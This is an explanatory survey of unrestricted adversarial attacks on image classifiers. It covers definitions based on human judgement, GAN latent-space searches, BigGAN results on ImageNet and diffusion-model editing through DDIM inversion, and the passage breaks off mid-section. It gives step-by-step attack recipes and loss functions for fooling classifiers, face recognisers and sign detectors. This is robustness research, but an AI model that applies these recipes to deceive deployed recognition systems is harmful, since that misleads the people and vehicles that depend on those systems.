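# Unrestricted attacks on image classifiers with GANs and diffusion models: how they work, how often they succeed and whether people notice

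## What makes an adversarial image unrestricted

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Most of the classifiers in this field are trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, such as green lizard and teddy bear. They do well on ordinary photographs, but researchers have known since at least 2013 that people can deliberately cause them to make mistakes. An adversarial example is an image made so that a classifier labels it incorrectly while a person still sees what it shows.

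Until about 2018, attackers made nearly all adversarial images under a strict limit. They could change each pixel only by a tiny amount, which was assumed to be too small for anyone to notice. An unrestricted attack drops this limit. The attacker may recolour a photograph, repaint parts of it with a generative model (a network that produces images), or make a new picture with no original. Without the limit, people have to check that the picture still shows what it showed before and does not look tampered with, both of which the limit was supposed to ensure.

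### A small change with a limit on it

Write f for the classifier, x for a photograph that f labels correctly, and x′ for the attacker's version. In the ordinary case the attacker needs f(x′) ≠ f(x) and must also keep to

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The l-infinity norm on the left is the largest change to any single colour value. Each pixel has three such values (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. Under the common budget ε = 4/255, each value can move by at most 4 steps out of 255, but an attack can change all 268,203 values in a picture 299 pixels square. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reproduces the field's standard example, a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon after a change too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. People find no meaningful structure in the change even when it is magnified enough to see.

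Attackers find the change with the same tool that trains the classifier. Training works on the loss L, a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and moves the weights so that the loss falls. The attacker leaves the weights alone, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, and moves the pixels so that the loss rises. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α:

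x′ ← Π(x′ + α · sign(∇L)),

where Π pulls any value that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single test images and found that the loss ended at much the same height each time. On that evidence they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. All of this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker can read the gradients of the victim model, the classifier under attack. Without that access, the attacker can make the image on a surrogate model, a classifier they can fully inspect, and then try it on the victim. That is a transfer attack.

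Adversarial training turns PGD into a defence. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a problem with one optimisation inside another:

minimise over weights θ the average of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where y is the correct label and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. In practice PGD finds a bad change δ for each training image, and the classifier then trains on the altered image with its correct label. The result is a robust classifier, and it is robust to the changes in S. Mądry and colleagues took S to be the l-infinity ball and remarked that fuller notions of perceptual similarity were an important direction for later research. A photograph in which the wall behind the subject has gone from white to blue lies far outside that ball, so the training objective simply does not cover it. This is the opening that unrestricted attacks use.

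Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) show in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that a small Lp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two pictures to look alike. A slight rotation or shift leaves a picture looking nearly the same, yet in their examples it changed at least one colour value by 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it changed 3,010 of the 3,072 values in the picture. They also altered about 4% of the pixels in handwritten digits, an amount comparable to earlier attacks, and people then named the digits correctly only 3% of the time. The digits were 28 pixels across, and the team designed the changes to mislead people as well as networks, so, as they acknowledge, the result shows what the norm permits and not what a typical attack does.

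Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, ran the test on normal-sized ImageNet photographs. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change until the picture looked just noticeably different from the original. On a photograph of a cat, the median change needed before people noticed was 35 steps for a patch of 8 by 12 pixels but only 12 steps for a patch of 101 by 101 pixels, so one l-infinity threshold cannot fit both. Other pixel norms have a similar problem. The team also changed 288 red values on the same cat, either scattered over the picture or gathered around the eyes. If s values each change by a, the p-norm of the change is a · s^(1/p) regardless of where the values are, so if a pixel norm measured visibility, people would notice both changes at the same strength. The median was 62 for the scattered values and 37 for those around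 the eyes.

The study had only 42 usable participants and three photographs, and people could flip back to the original, which a real viewer usually cannot do. Still, one clear counterexample is enough for the argument. All four thresholds are also well above 4, which suggests that the customary budget is more cautious than wrong. Its main fault is that it leaves out changes such as a rotation, a new coat of paint or a different background. Sen and colleagues also asked why the field relied on pixel norms. They found 27 well-cited papers that used these norms, half of them because other papers had.

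### Definitions that drop the norm

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, define the term through human judgement and leave pixel distance out. Let O be the set of images that look realistic to people, and let o(x) be the label that people give to an image x in that set. An unrestricted adversarial example is then any x in O with

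f(x) ≠ o(x).

The motivating example for the definition is a stop sign. Putting stickers on an existing sign is a perturbation, but an attacker could instead manufacture a new sign in another font and a smaller size. The new sign isn't a perturbation of anything, but it is still dangerous if drivers recognise it and the car's classifier does not. Drivers don't have the old sign at hand for comparison, so closeness to an original doesn't matter here, and the definition doesn't mention an original.

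Song and colleagues' definition is very broad. It doesn't require an attacker, so an unaltered photo of a dog qualifies if the classifier labels it a cat. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* defines an adversarial example more narrowly, as one designed to cause a mistake. Song and colleagues also intended their definition to include every norm-bounded adversarial example, along with others that the norm bound excludes.

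The hard part is determining o(x). With a tiny perturbation, an attacker can assume the label stays the same, but a picture made from scratch has no label until someone looks at it. Song and colleagues showed each image to five crowd workers and took the majority answer, with an "N/A" button for pictures that were not legitimate or belonged to no class. This is a decent test of the label but a weak test of realism, since a worker who recognises a smeary, obviously artificial 7 can still press 7.

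At about the same time, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest, which needed a strict rule for judging images because prize money depended on it. Contestants would defend or attack classifiers that sort pictures into birds and bicycles. A defence may abstain when unsure, but it loses if it gives a confident wrong answer on even one unambiguous image. An image counts as unambiguous only if at least three judges see it and all of them agree that it is definitely one class and definitely not the other. The answer sheet defines "definitely" as being confident that no other judge will say the opposite. The bird or bicycle must also be complete, unobstructed and large enough to fill at least half the picture. Paintings, toys and sculptures don't qualify, but photorealistic renderings do. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial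 Examples Challenge* gives a bird riding a bicycle as an example of an ambiguous image, and an aerial view of a park as one where the answer is not obvious.

The Brown rule prevents attackers from counting ambiguous pictures as successes. If judges would disagree about what a picture shows, a classifier's "mistake" on it proves nothing. But the judges aren't asked whether the picture has been edited.

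Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing with human raters whether such images look untouched, put that question at the centre. Their definition starts from an original photograph x that has exactly one correct label, which the classifier gets right. The attacker applies some transformation that no pixel norm limits, and the result x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

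1. People most often give x′ the same label as x.
2. The classifier gives x′ a different label from the one people give it.
3. The average human rating of how modified x′ looks differs from the average for originals by no more than a tolerance Δ.

Like Brown's rule, the requirement of a single correct label prevents attackers from exploiting ambiguous images. Some ImageNet photographs show both a ski and an alp, so changing the classifier's answer from one to the other would not make it wrong.

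For the third condition, raters score one picture at a time from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), and Δ is 0.2. Fazlija and colleagues chose this value because, when they repeatedly drew groups of 50 raters from their pool, the average score for real photographs varied by nearly that much from group to group. The statistical test applies the condition to averages over many pictures, so it describes an attack better than it describes any single image. Altered images would also fail if people rated them as clearly more real than real photographs. Raters are asked only about modification, so their scores don't measure whether an image keeps its original label.

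Attacks that keep a norm budget inside a generative model's internal code still count as unrestricted under this definition, because the pixels remain free.

All three definitions require that the classifier is wrong and that people still see the correct class, and none uses a norm to limit the pixels. It makes sense to call any image that meets these conditions an "unrestricted adversarial example" and to treat the claim that it also looks unaltered as separate, needing evidence for each attack. Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks, and none met this further standard.

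### Four properties and four pictures

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from treating four properties as one. Label preservation means that people give the altered image the same class as the original. Realism means that the image could pass for a photograph. Closeness is how near the image is to one particular original, measured in pixels or some other way. Imperceptibility means that people rate altered images as no more modified than untouched ones, within a stated tolerance. A good photograph with a tiny perturbation usually has all four, which is probably why researchers had little need to distinguish them before. As the changes get larger, images soon lose some of these properties while keeping others.

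In one photograph from the SCOOTER set, an attack turned a green lizard a prominent, unrealistic red. Most people would still call the animal a lizard, but the ImageNet class is "green lizard", and a zoologist and a crowd worker could well disagree about whether a red one belongs in it. The outline and pose are unchanged, so the image is close to the original by any edge-based measure but very far from it by l-infinity distance. It is neither realistic nor imperceptibly changed, because the red looks wrong. A plausible brown might have produced just as large a pixel distance, yet a rater who never saw the original might not have objected.

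A flawless synthetic image of a dog is realistic, and everyone agrees on its label, but closeness is undefined because there is no original. Fazlija and colleagues leave such images out of their definition for simplicity, since two of its conditions compare x′ with x. Imperceptibility in the sense of the rating test can still be measured by mixing a batch of synthetic dogs with a batch of real dog photographs and comparing the average ratings.

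Suppose next that an attacker redraws a photograph of a bicycle as a watercolour. People still see a bicycle in the same layout, but nobody would take the image for a photograph. They would notice the change at once if the image appeared among photographs, but might not if it appeared among watercolours. Fazlija and colleagues allow for this by defining imperceptibility relative to the source of the original images, not by photorealism, so the same test could apply to paintings or computer-generated scenes.

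The last picture is an old indoor snapshot, grainy and yellow from the lamp, that nobody has edited. Its distance from the original is therefore zero, but raters may well mark it as modified. Fazlija and colleagues warned their raters that the photographs date from the early 2000s and that artificial light can produce odd colours, but the real photographs still averaged only between about 0.6 and 1.0 on a scale that goes up to 2. Raters report whether a picture looks edited, so an attack's score has to be compared with the score of real photographs from the same source. An attack that scored 0.9 would look like a failure against a perfect 2, even though real photographs score about the same.

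Which of these pictures count as unrestricted depends on the definition. In the table, all four are assumed to be misclassified, and Brown's rule for birds and bicycles is extended to other objects.

| Picture | Song and colleagues | Brown and colleagues | Fazlija and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard recoloured red | Counts if people accept it as legitimate and name the right class | Counts if every judge is certain of the class | Fails if pictures like it rate as clearly more modified than originals |
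| Synthetic dog, no original | Counts | Counts, as a photorealistic rendering | Outside the definition |
| Photograph redrawn as a watercolour | Depends on how strictly one reads "realistic" | Does not count, as a depiction | Fails among photographs; could pass among watercolours |
| Untouched grainy snapshot | Counts, though nobody attacked anything | Counts if the object is clear | Does not count, since the classifier must get the original right |

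### GANs and their latent space

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator g takes a list of random numbers z, the latent, and turns it into an image g(z). The discriminator d takes an image and returns an estimate of how likely it is to be a real one from the training set. In the original form the two share one objective,

min over g, max over d: average of log d(x) over real images + average of log(1 − d(g(z))) over latents.

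Training adjusts d to separate real images from generated ones, and g to make that separation harder. After enough rounds, the generator turns almost any typical z into a plausible picture. The generator can also take a label y, written g(z, y), to control what the picture shows. Song and colleagues used AC-GAN, which adds an auxiliary classifier that learns to predict the labels of both real and generated images. Training therefore also pushes the generator to produce images that match their labels, such as a recognizable dog for the label "dog".

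The latent z is a short list of numbers, and nearby values of z give related pictures. A small step in z can turn a head or lighten a background, changing thousands of pixels together in a way that still looks like a picture. The attacker can therefore run gradient steps on z, where PGD would run them on pixels, until f(g(z, y)) ≠ y. In *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020) used GANs to make logos that traffic-sign detectors take for signs. They point out that latents from outside the distribution used in training give unnatural images, so they added a penalty to their search to keep z near that distribution. An attacker who wants to alter a given photograph must also first find a z that reproduces it, and such a z may not exist.

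### Diffusion models, latent diffusion and DDIM inversion

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Start with an image z₀ and mix it with random noise ε (the usual letter, unrelated to the norm budget above):

zₜ = √(ᾱₜ) · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε.

ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. At ᾱₜ = 0.5, the image and the noise have equal weights of about 0.71. At ᾱₜ = 0.01, the image has a weight of 0.1 and the picture is almost pure noise. The network takes zₜ and t as inputs and is trained to output ε̂, a prediction of the added noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of tens or hundreds of steps. A class label or a text prompt can steer the prediction. Guidance can also steer it by adding a gradient to each denoising step, which pushes the picture towards a chosen property, and an attacker can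 choose misclassification as that property.

Running all those steps on full-size images is slow, so latent diffusion adds an autoencoder, a pair of networks called the encoder and the decoder. The encoder compresses the image into a smaller grid of numbers, the diffusion model works only on that grid, and the decoder turns the result back into pixels. Stable Diffusion, a widely used latent diffusion model, compresses a 512-by-512 colour image from 786,432 values to 16,384, a factor of 48. Here z₀ is the compressed grid rather than the image. Each cell of the grid corresponds to a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, so an attacker who changes the grid cannot alter a single pixel on its own. The compression also loses detail, starting with small lettering and fine texture.

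To edit an existing photograph, the attacker needs a noisy latent that leads back to it. The ordinary noising formula does not supply one, because it throws in random noise, and denoising from there produces a similar picture at best. DDIM, short for denoising diffusion implicit models, offers a sampler with no randomness in its steps. From zₜ it first estimates the clean image,

ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √(ᾱₜ),

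and then mixes the same predicted noise back in at the next lower level:

zₜ₋₁ = √(ᾱₜ₋₁) · ẑ₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) · ε̂.

The same starting latent always gives the same picture. DDIM inversion runs the sampling steps in reverse, from the photograph to higher noise levels, with t + 1 in place of t − 1 in the last formula. The final latent is roughly the one from which the sampler would have produced the photograph. An attacker can adjust this latent and run the sampler forward again to get an altered version. They can also stop the inversion partway, while the latent still holds most of the photograph's layout.

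The inversion is only approximate. Exactly reversing the step from zₜ₊₁ to zₜ would require the noise prediction at zₜ₊₁, but zₜ₊₁ is what the inversion is trying to find, so the method uses the prediction at zₜ instead. The error is small when the steps are small, but it accumulates, and practical attacks save time by taking fewer, larger steps. Two of the attacks in the SCOOTER study used 20 and 50 steps. A photograph that goes through the encoder, inversion, sampler and decoder therefore comes back slightly different even when the attacker has changed nothing.

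## Attacks that search the latent space of a GAN

If nearby latents give related images, an attacker can search the images a GAN can generate for ones that a classifier gets wrong. Song and colleagues built the attack that later work of this kind most often uses as a baseline. They tested it on three simple datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers from Google Street View, 32 × 32 pixels) and CelebA (celebrity photographs, which they sorted into male and female).

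### Three terms in one loss

The attacker first trains an AC-GAN on as many images as they can get. They then choose the class y that people should see, say a 3, and the wrong class t that the victim should report, say an 8. They draw a random latent z⁰ and, starting from there, run gradient descent on z to reduce

L = −log f(t | g(z, y)) + λ₁ · (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − z⁰ᵢ| − r, 0) − λ₂ · log c(y | g(z, y)).

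Here f(t | ·) is the victim's confidence in the wrong class, c(y | ·) is the auxiliary classifier's confidence in the intended class, m is the number of values in the latent, r is a small radius, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights.

The first term falls as the victim's confidence that the image is an 8 increases. Without it, nothing would push the search away from ordinary 3s. The second term is zero while every component of z stays within r of its starting value, and rises steadily beyond that. Song and colleagues added it because the search might otherwise end at the same image every time for a given class. It also keeps z close to a latent that already produces a recognisable 3, provided the GAN works well.

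The third term penalises images that the auxiliary classifier no longer classifies as a 3. It is needed because the easiest way to make the target classifier output 8 is to generate an actual 8. The term works only if the two classifiers make different mistakes; otherwise the first and third terms conflict. Song and colleagues hypothesised that the two classifiers are relatively uncorrelated. They set the term's weight, λ₂, to 0 in every MNIST attack, so it had no effect on the digit results there. They used it only on SVHN and CelebA.

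Each search runs for 100 to 500 steps. If the victim still classifies the picture correctly, the attacker discards it and starts again from a new z⁰. Every picture kept therefore fools the victim, but people may no longer see a 3. The reported success rate is the share of kept pictures in which people still see a 3, and it excludes the failed starts.

Song and colleagues give a reason to expect the classifier to fail before the generator does. A generator produces an image from a few numbers, so it has far fewer inputs than a classifier, which takes in all the pixels. They proved that, for random linear maps with independent, bounded weights, a small change to every input moves each output less when there are fewer inputs. Real networks are neither random nor linear, and the team acknowledges that it has not rigorously extended the result to them.

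### Results on digits and faces

The first targets were two certified classifiers for MNIST. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given image, no change to its pixels within a stated limit can alter the classifier's answer. For a limit of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the proofs guarantee that attacks within the limit succeed at most 35.0% of the time against one classifier and 5.8% against the other. Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images per digit against each classifier and had success rates of 86.6% and 88.8%. The proofs still hold because they cover small changes to existing images, and these images are new. Success rates were at least 80% for every digit except 1, where they were 48.3% and 57.3%, probably because a 1 can't be altered much before it becomes something else.

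They attacked adversarially trained classifiers with 100 pictures for each pair of intended and wrong classes. They also tried adding a small trainable pixel perturbation to the generated picture.

| Dataset | Accuracy on ordinary images | PGD success | GAN attack | GAN attack with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
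| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The PGD column is only a reference point. The PGD attacks could make only small changes to an image, but they succeeded if the classifier gave any wrong label, whereas the GAN attack had to make it give a chosen wrong label.

All of these success rates depend on how crowd workers labeled the pictures. As a check, Song and colleagues had workers label ordinary MNIST digits, and the majority vote matched the true label 99.6% of the time. On the adversarial pictures, all five workers agreed only about half the time, depending on the dataset, so a rule that requires unanimity, such as the one Brown and colleagues proposed, would have discarded many of the successes. Song and colleagues also chose digits and gender because workers find them less ambiguous than the classes in richer datasets, so the success rates may not hold for 1,000 classes.

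In a separate test on MNIST, Song and colleagues measured how well people could tell adversarial pictures from real ones. They first raised the PGD budget to 0.31 against one certified classifier and 0.2 against the other, so that PGD succeeded about as often as their own attack. Workers then saw an adversarial picture beside a random real digit and had to say which was synthetic. They were right 92.9% and 87.6% of the time for PGD, and 76.8% and 78.2% for the GAN pictures. The GAN attack was less conspicuous, but people still spotted it far more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

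The pictures transferred poorly to other classifiers. Song and colleagues tested those that had fooled the adversarially trained MNIST network and that people had labelled correctly. A network of the same design without adversarial training still classified 95.1% of them correctly. One certified classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 63.0% with added noise, the largest drop.

### Starting from a real image

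Song's attack invents its pictures. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, had already described a search that begins with an existing image x. They train a generator G and, separately, an inverter I, a network that maps an image back to a latent. The attack then looks for

z* = the z closest to I(x) for which f(G(z)) ≠ f(x).

The attack doesn't need the classifier's gradients. It draws 5,000 random latents within a small distance of I(x), the latent for the original image x, and runs the classifier on the images they generate. If no prediction changes, it widens the distance by 0.01 and tries again. A second version starts with a wide range and narrows it, which made the search about four times faster.

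The formula requires the classifier's answer to change, but it does not require that people still see the original class. On MNIST the results look reasonable. For example, dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 makes the classifier report a 3. Zhao and colleagues also tried photographs of churches and towers, 64 pixels square, against a classifier that was only 71.3% accurate. The search got churches classified as towers by sharpening roofs, narrowing buildings and in some cases changing a tree into a tower. The classifier may be right to answer "tower" if the altered picture contains one.

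### Training the generator to attack

A search has to start afresh for every picture. In *AT-GAN*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) avoid this by training a generator to produce adversarial pictures directly. They train an ordinary GAN, copy its generator, and adjust the copy with two losses. One rewards pictures that the classifier under attack mislabels, and the other penalises the pixel distance between the two generators' pictures for the same z. Any random latent should then give an adversarial picture in a single pass. Wang and colleagues report success rates above 98% on three ordinarily trained MNIST classifiers. On adversarially trained ones, they report the highest average rate of the attacks they compared. They also used CelebA and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures.

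Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, criticise AT-GAN because its distance penalty keeps each picture close to the one the original generator would have made, which makes the attack less unrestricted than it sounds. They also object that its success rates assume every picture keeps its intended label, without having people check. Their own method drops the penalty and relies on the GAN's usual discriminator to keep the pictures realistic.

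This was hard to train. They measured the angle between the gradient that improves realism and the gradient that fools the victim. In a GAN trained from scratch, the two gradients came to point in nearly opposite directions. Starting from an already trained GAN reduced this conflict. They also applied the attack loss on only a random subset of training steps and used the ordinary GAN loss on the rest.

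On MNIST, people gave the intended label to 80% of the pictures that fooled the stronger of the two certified classifiers, while Song's attack had reached 88.8% on the same classifier. The pictures looked about as real as Song's. People took the synthetic digit for the real one in 24% of pairs, against 21.8% for Song's. The attack's advantage is that it keeps working when the defender trains on its output. Adversarial training quickly stopped Song's attack, because its generator never changes and the classifier can learn the region it searches. Dunn and colleagues retrained their generator after each round of defence and still fooled the classifier more than 80% of the time after 30 rounds. Training on pictures like Song's also lowers accuracy on clean images, according to *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021).

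### Named attributes, StyleGAN and attacks without gradients

Most directions in a latent space don't correspond to a named attribute. *SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a model that edits labelled attributes of a picture, such as hair colour, and searches for an edit that makes the attacked model fail. (SemAdv, a simple shift of hue and saturation, is a different attack.) The paper reports high success rates at producing wrong answers chosen by the attacker, in both white-box and black-box settings, on face recognition and street-view images. The attacker can say exactly what changed, but needs training images with attribute labels, and ImageNet's standard labels name only the object.

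StyleGAN, a family of GANs known for high-resolution pictures, has latent variables that act at different scales, so an attacker can choose between coarse and fine changes. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses this control in its attack and includes a user study of realism.

Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, attack a classifier that returns only its top label. Suppose the attacker wants a picture of Bob that a face recogniser classifies as Alice. An encoder turns a photograph of each person into a StyleGAN2 latent of 18 × 512 values. The search starts at Alice's latent and moves towards Bob's while keeping the label "Alice". It adapts HopSkipJump, an existing pixel attack that locates the edge of a class by repeated halving and estimates the edge's direction from the labels of random nearby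 points.

Latent-HSJA has a 100% success rate by design, because its image counts as adversarial from the first step, even while it still shows Alice. The useful measure is therefore how close the image gets to Bob. Na and colleagues report this as LPIPS, a distance between two images computed from neural-network features, on a recogniser with 307 identities. After 500 queries, the distance was 0.164 for their attack and 0.313 for HopSkipJump on pixels, where lower is closer. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump was closer, at 0.029 against 0.049. They measure the pixel attack's distance from Bob's photograph but the latent attack's distance from StyleGAN2's reconstruction of it. This favours the latent attack, because it leaves out the error from encoding Bob.

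With permission, Na and colleagues also attacked Clarifai's commercial celebrity recogniser, which recognises over 10,000 faces. Five runs of about 20,000 queries each gave a mean LPIPS of 0.125, noticeably worse than on their own model. At the quoted price of $0.001 per query, one run costs about $20. They acknowledge that a picture sometimes looks wrong even when its latent is close to Bob's, and they did not ask people to judge whose faces the pictures show.

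### What happened on ImageNet

None of the success rates so far come from ImageNet. The ImageNet evidence discussed here is thin. It comes from three papers, all of which use BigGAN, a generator that takes an ImageNet class as input, and none of it comes from StyleGAN.

Dunn and colleagues applied their 2019 method to a pretrained BigGAN. After 40 training steps, more than 99% of its pictures fooled ResNet-152, a standard ImageNet classifier. Making the classifier choose a particular wrong class was harder. After about 100 steps, this typically worked for just over 10% of pictures. No people judged the ImageNet pictures, so the 99% includes any that no longer showed their intended class. The Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality where higher is better, typically fell from 70 to 12.

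In *AdvDiff*, Dai, Liang and Xiao ran Song's attack as a baseline for their own, which steers a diffusion model. They replaced AC-GAN, which performs poorly on ImageNet, with BigGAN and an older generator called SAGAN. The table gives their results against ResNet50, another standard classifier. DiffPure is a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean each image before classification. FID measures how much the generated images as a set differ from real ones, so lower is better. Precision estimates the share of generated images that resemble real ones.

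| | SAGAN | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Success, no defence | 99.3% | 96.8% |
| Success, adversarially trained | 80.6% | 81.5% |
| Success, DiffPure | 30.5% | 40.1% |
| FID before and after the attack | 41.9 → 52.8 | 19.3 → 25.4 |
| Inception Score before and after | 26.7 → 12.5 | 250.3 → 129.4 |
| Precision before and after | 0.50 → 0.58 | 0.95 → 0.81 |

The BigGAN pictures also fooled classifiers that the attacker had not used, though less often: 30.8% of the time for ResNet-152, 35.3% for Inception v3 and 30.1% for ViT-B, a transformer.

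Dai and colleagues' figures do not fully support their conclusion that GANs may be unsuitable for this kind of attack. BigGAN's precision falls, but SAGAN's rises. The Inception Score is computed from a classifier's predictions, so, as they note, it drops when adversarial images fool that classifier too, whether or not the images look worse. The fall from 70 to 12 in the earlier BigGAN experiment may therefore overstate the loss of quality. FID rose by 31% both for BigGAN and for their own diffusion attack, which started from a better score. Diffusion gave better images in absolute terms, but by this measure the attack did no more relative damage to BigGAN.

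*Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020) changes the numbers passed between BigGAN's layers as well as the input latent. Early layers control large features such as the shape of a building, and late layers control texture. For each picture, the attack picks a random wrong class and gradually allows larger changes until the classifier outputs that class. In one case, the classifier labelled a volcano "goldfish" after the sky darkened, lava erupted and rocks appeared in the foreground. Five human judges then vote on whether the picture still belongs to its original class.

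In one experiment, training classifiers against small pixel changes protected them from changes of texture but made them easier to fool with changes of shape and layout. Changes to BigGAN's first six layers, which affect shape and layout, had to reach an average size of 89 to fool an ordinary ResNet50, but only 33 and 29 to fool two adversarially trained versions. For changes to the last six layers, which affect texture, the averages were 7.4 for the ordinary network and 141 and 102 for the adversarially trained ones.

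### Why 1,000 classes are hard for a GAN

The same experiment gives the clearest evidence on sample quality. Before any attack, the judges looked at about 192 BigGAN pictures per test and rejected about 53, or 28%, because they did not show the intended class. The classifier had already assigned these pictures to that class. An attack on ImageNet that assumes the generator's labels are correct therefore starts with a large error, which automatic success rates do not reveal.

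Pushing the latent out of its training range, which Kotuliak and colleagues had to guard against, makes the problem worse. Dai and colleagues say that GAN latents have few dimensions, so a small push can change the whole picture. They find that this often distorts the image or flips its label, meaning that the picture really does show the wrong class. Of their three example BigGAN mushrooms, all of which fool the classifier, they count only one as good quality. But their formula for GAN attacks contains only the victim's loss. It omits the terms that Song and colleagues added to keep z near its start and to preserve the label, and the second term needs an auxiliary classifier, which BigGAN lacks. If they ran the baseline that way, some of the flipped labels come from the missing safeguards rather than from GANs themselves.

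Inverting real photographs is another obstacle. Latent-HSJA works only if the classifier gives the reconstruction the same label as the photograph, and Na and colleagues selected 100 images that met this condition. They used a trained encoder because they found that fitting a latent to each photograph by gradient descent overfits, which can make the attack fail. *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* describes computing latents for a whole large dataset as computationally prohibitive. Na's team worked with faces, which share one layout, and neither they nor Zhao's team tried to invert ImageNet photographs. It is therefore plausible that GANs invert photographs badly across 1,000 classes, but the evidence is indirect.

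## Attacks that edit a photograph through a diffusion model

An attacker can get a latent for a particular photograph much more easily with DDIM inversion than with a GAN. Since 2023, researchers have built a family of attacks that use this method. The attacker takes the photograph part or all of the way to noise, changes the result slightly, and uses the model to turn it back into a picture.

Most of these attacks are designed to transfer to other classifiers, so the classifier used during editing is a surrogate. The attacks differ mainly in how they keep the edited picture close to the original and how they handle the large amount of memory needed to compute the gradient.

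### The shared recipe

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the general form of the attack in *IDATA*. The attacker has a photograph x with correct label y, a latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, and a surrogate classifier f.

1. Encode the photograph into the compressed latent z₀.
2. Run DDIM inversion for τ steps to reach the noisy latent z_τ.
3. Add a perturbation δ, a grid of adjustable numbers: ẑ_τ = z_τ + δ.
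4. Denoise for τ steps with ẑₜ₋₁ = aₜ · ẑₜ + bₜ · ε̂(ẑₜ, t, C). Here C is a text prompt, often just the name of the correct class.
5. Decode ẑ₀ into a picture, x_adv.
6. Run the surrogate on x_adv and compute the loss.
7. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, update δ, and return to step 3.

The formula in step 4 is the DDIM sampling step with its terms regrouped, and the noise schedule fixes aₜ and bₜ. The basic recipe leaves the diffusion model's weights fixed and changes only δ, which has fairly few values. For a picture 224 pixels square, the size in many of these experiments, Stable Diffusion's latent has 3,136 values, while the picture has 150,528.

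The loss has two parts:

L(δ) = −CE(f(x_adv), y) + λ · distance(x, x_adv).

CE is the cross-entropy, which here equals minus the logarithm of the surrogate's confidence in the correct label. If that confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.01, CE rises from about 0.1 to 4.6, so minimising L pushes the confidence down. The second term grows as the new picture becomes less like the photograph, and λ sets its weight. Pan and colleagues use LPIPS as the distance and set λ to 2.

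The distance term has to preserve the label, because this loss has no equivalent of the auxiliary classifier that Song and colleagues used to keep a 3 looking like a 3. The prompt helps somewhat, since it includes the correct class name throughout denoising. The loss measures how close the edited image is to the original, but not whether people would notice the edit.

### How far to go towards noise

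The depth τ determines how much of the photograph the model must rebuild. A diffusion model forms the layout and large shapes in its first, noisiest denoising steps and fills in texture later. When τ is small, z_τ already contains the layout, so δ can mostly affect detail. A large τ introduces δ before the large shapes are fixed and passes it through many more steps, so the same small change can have much larger effects.

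Pan and colleagues invert the photograph through the first 20 steps of a 50-step schedule (τ = 20) and skip the 30 noisier steps. They chose this depth by comparing several values under an LPIPS cap of 0.14. Shallower inversions transferred less well to other classifiers, while 24 steps went over the cap and 20 gave an LPIPS of 0.13. The team chose the cap itself rather than deriving it from tests on people.

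The fraction of the schedule that an attack inverts seems to matter more than the number of steps. In *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Chen, Chen and colleagues invert 5 of 20 steps in their attack, DiffAttack. When they kept the 5 inversion steps but shortened the schedule to 10, the inversion went halfway to noise, and the structure of the pictures changed completely.

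### DiffAttack

DiffAttack optimises the noisy latent, which is equivalent to adding δ to it. (A later attack on purification defences has the same name.) DiffAttack adds two terms to the surrogate's loss, both using the attention layers in Stable Diffusion's denoising network.

Cross-attention is how the text prompt influences the picture. At each position in the image, the network computes a list of numbers, Q, from the image features, and for each word in the prompt it computes another list, K. The layer then calculates

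A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d),

where d is the length of the lists. The result contains one map per word, with high values where the image has a strong link to that word. Given a picture of bananas and a pineapple, the map for "pineapple" is high where the pineapple is.

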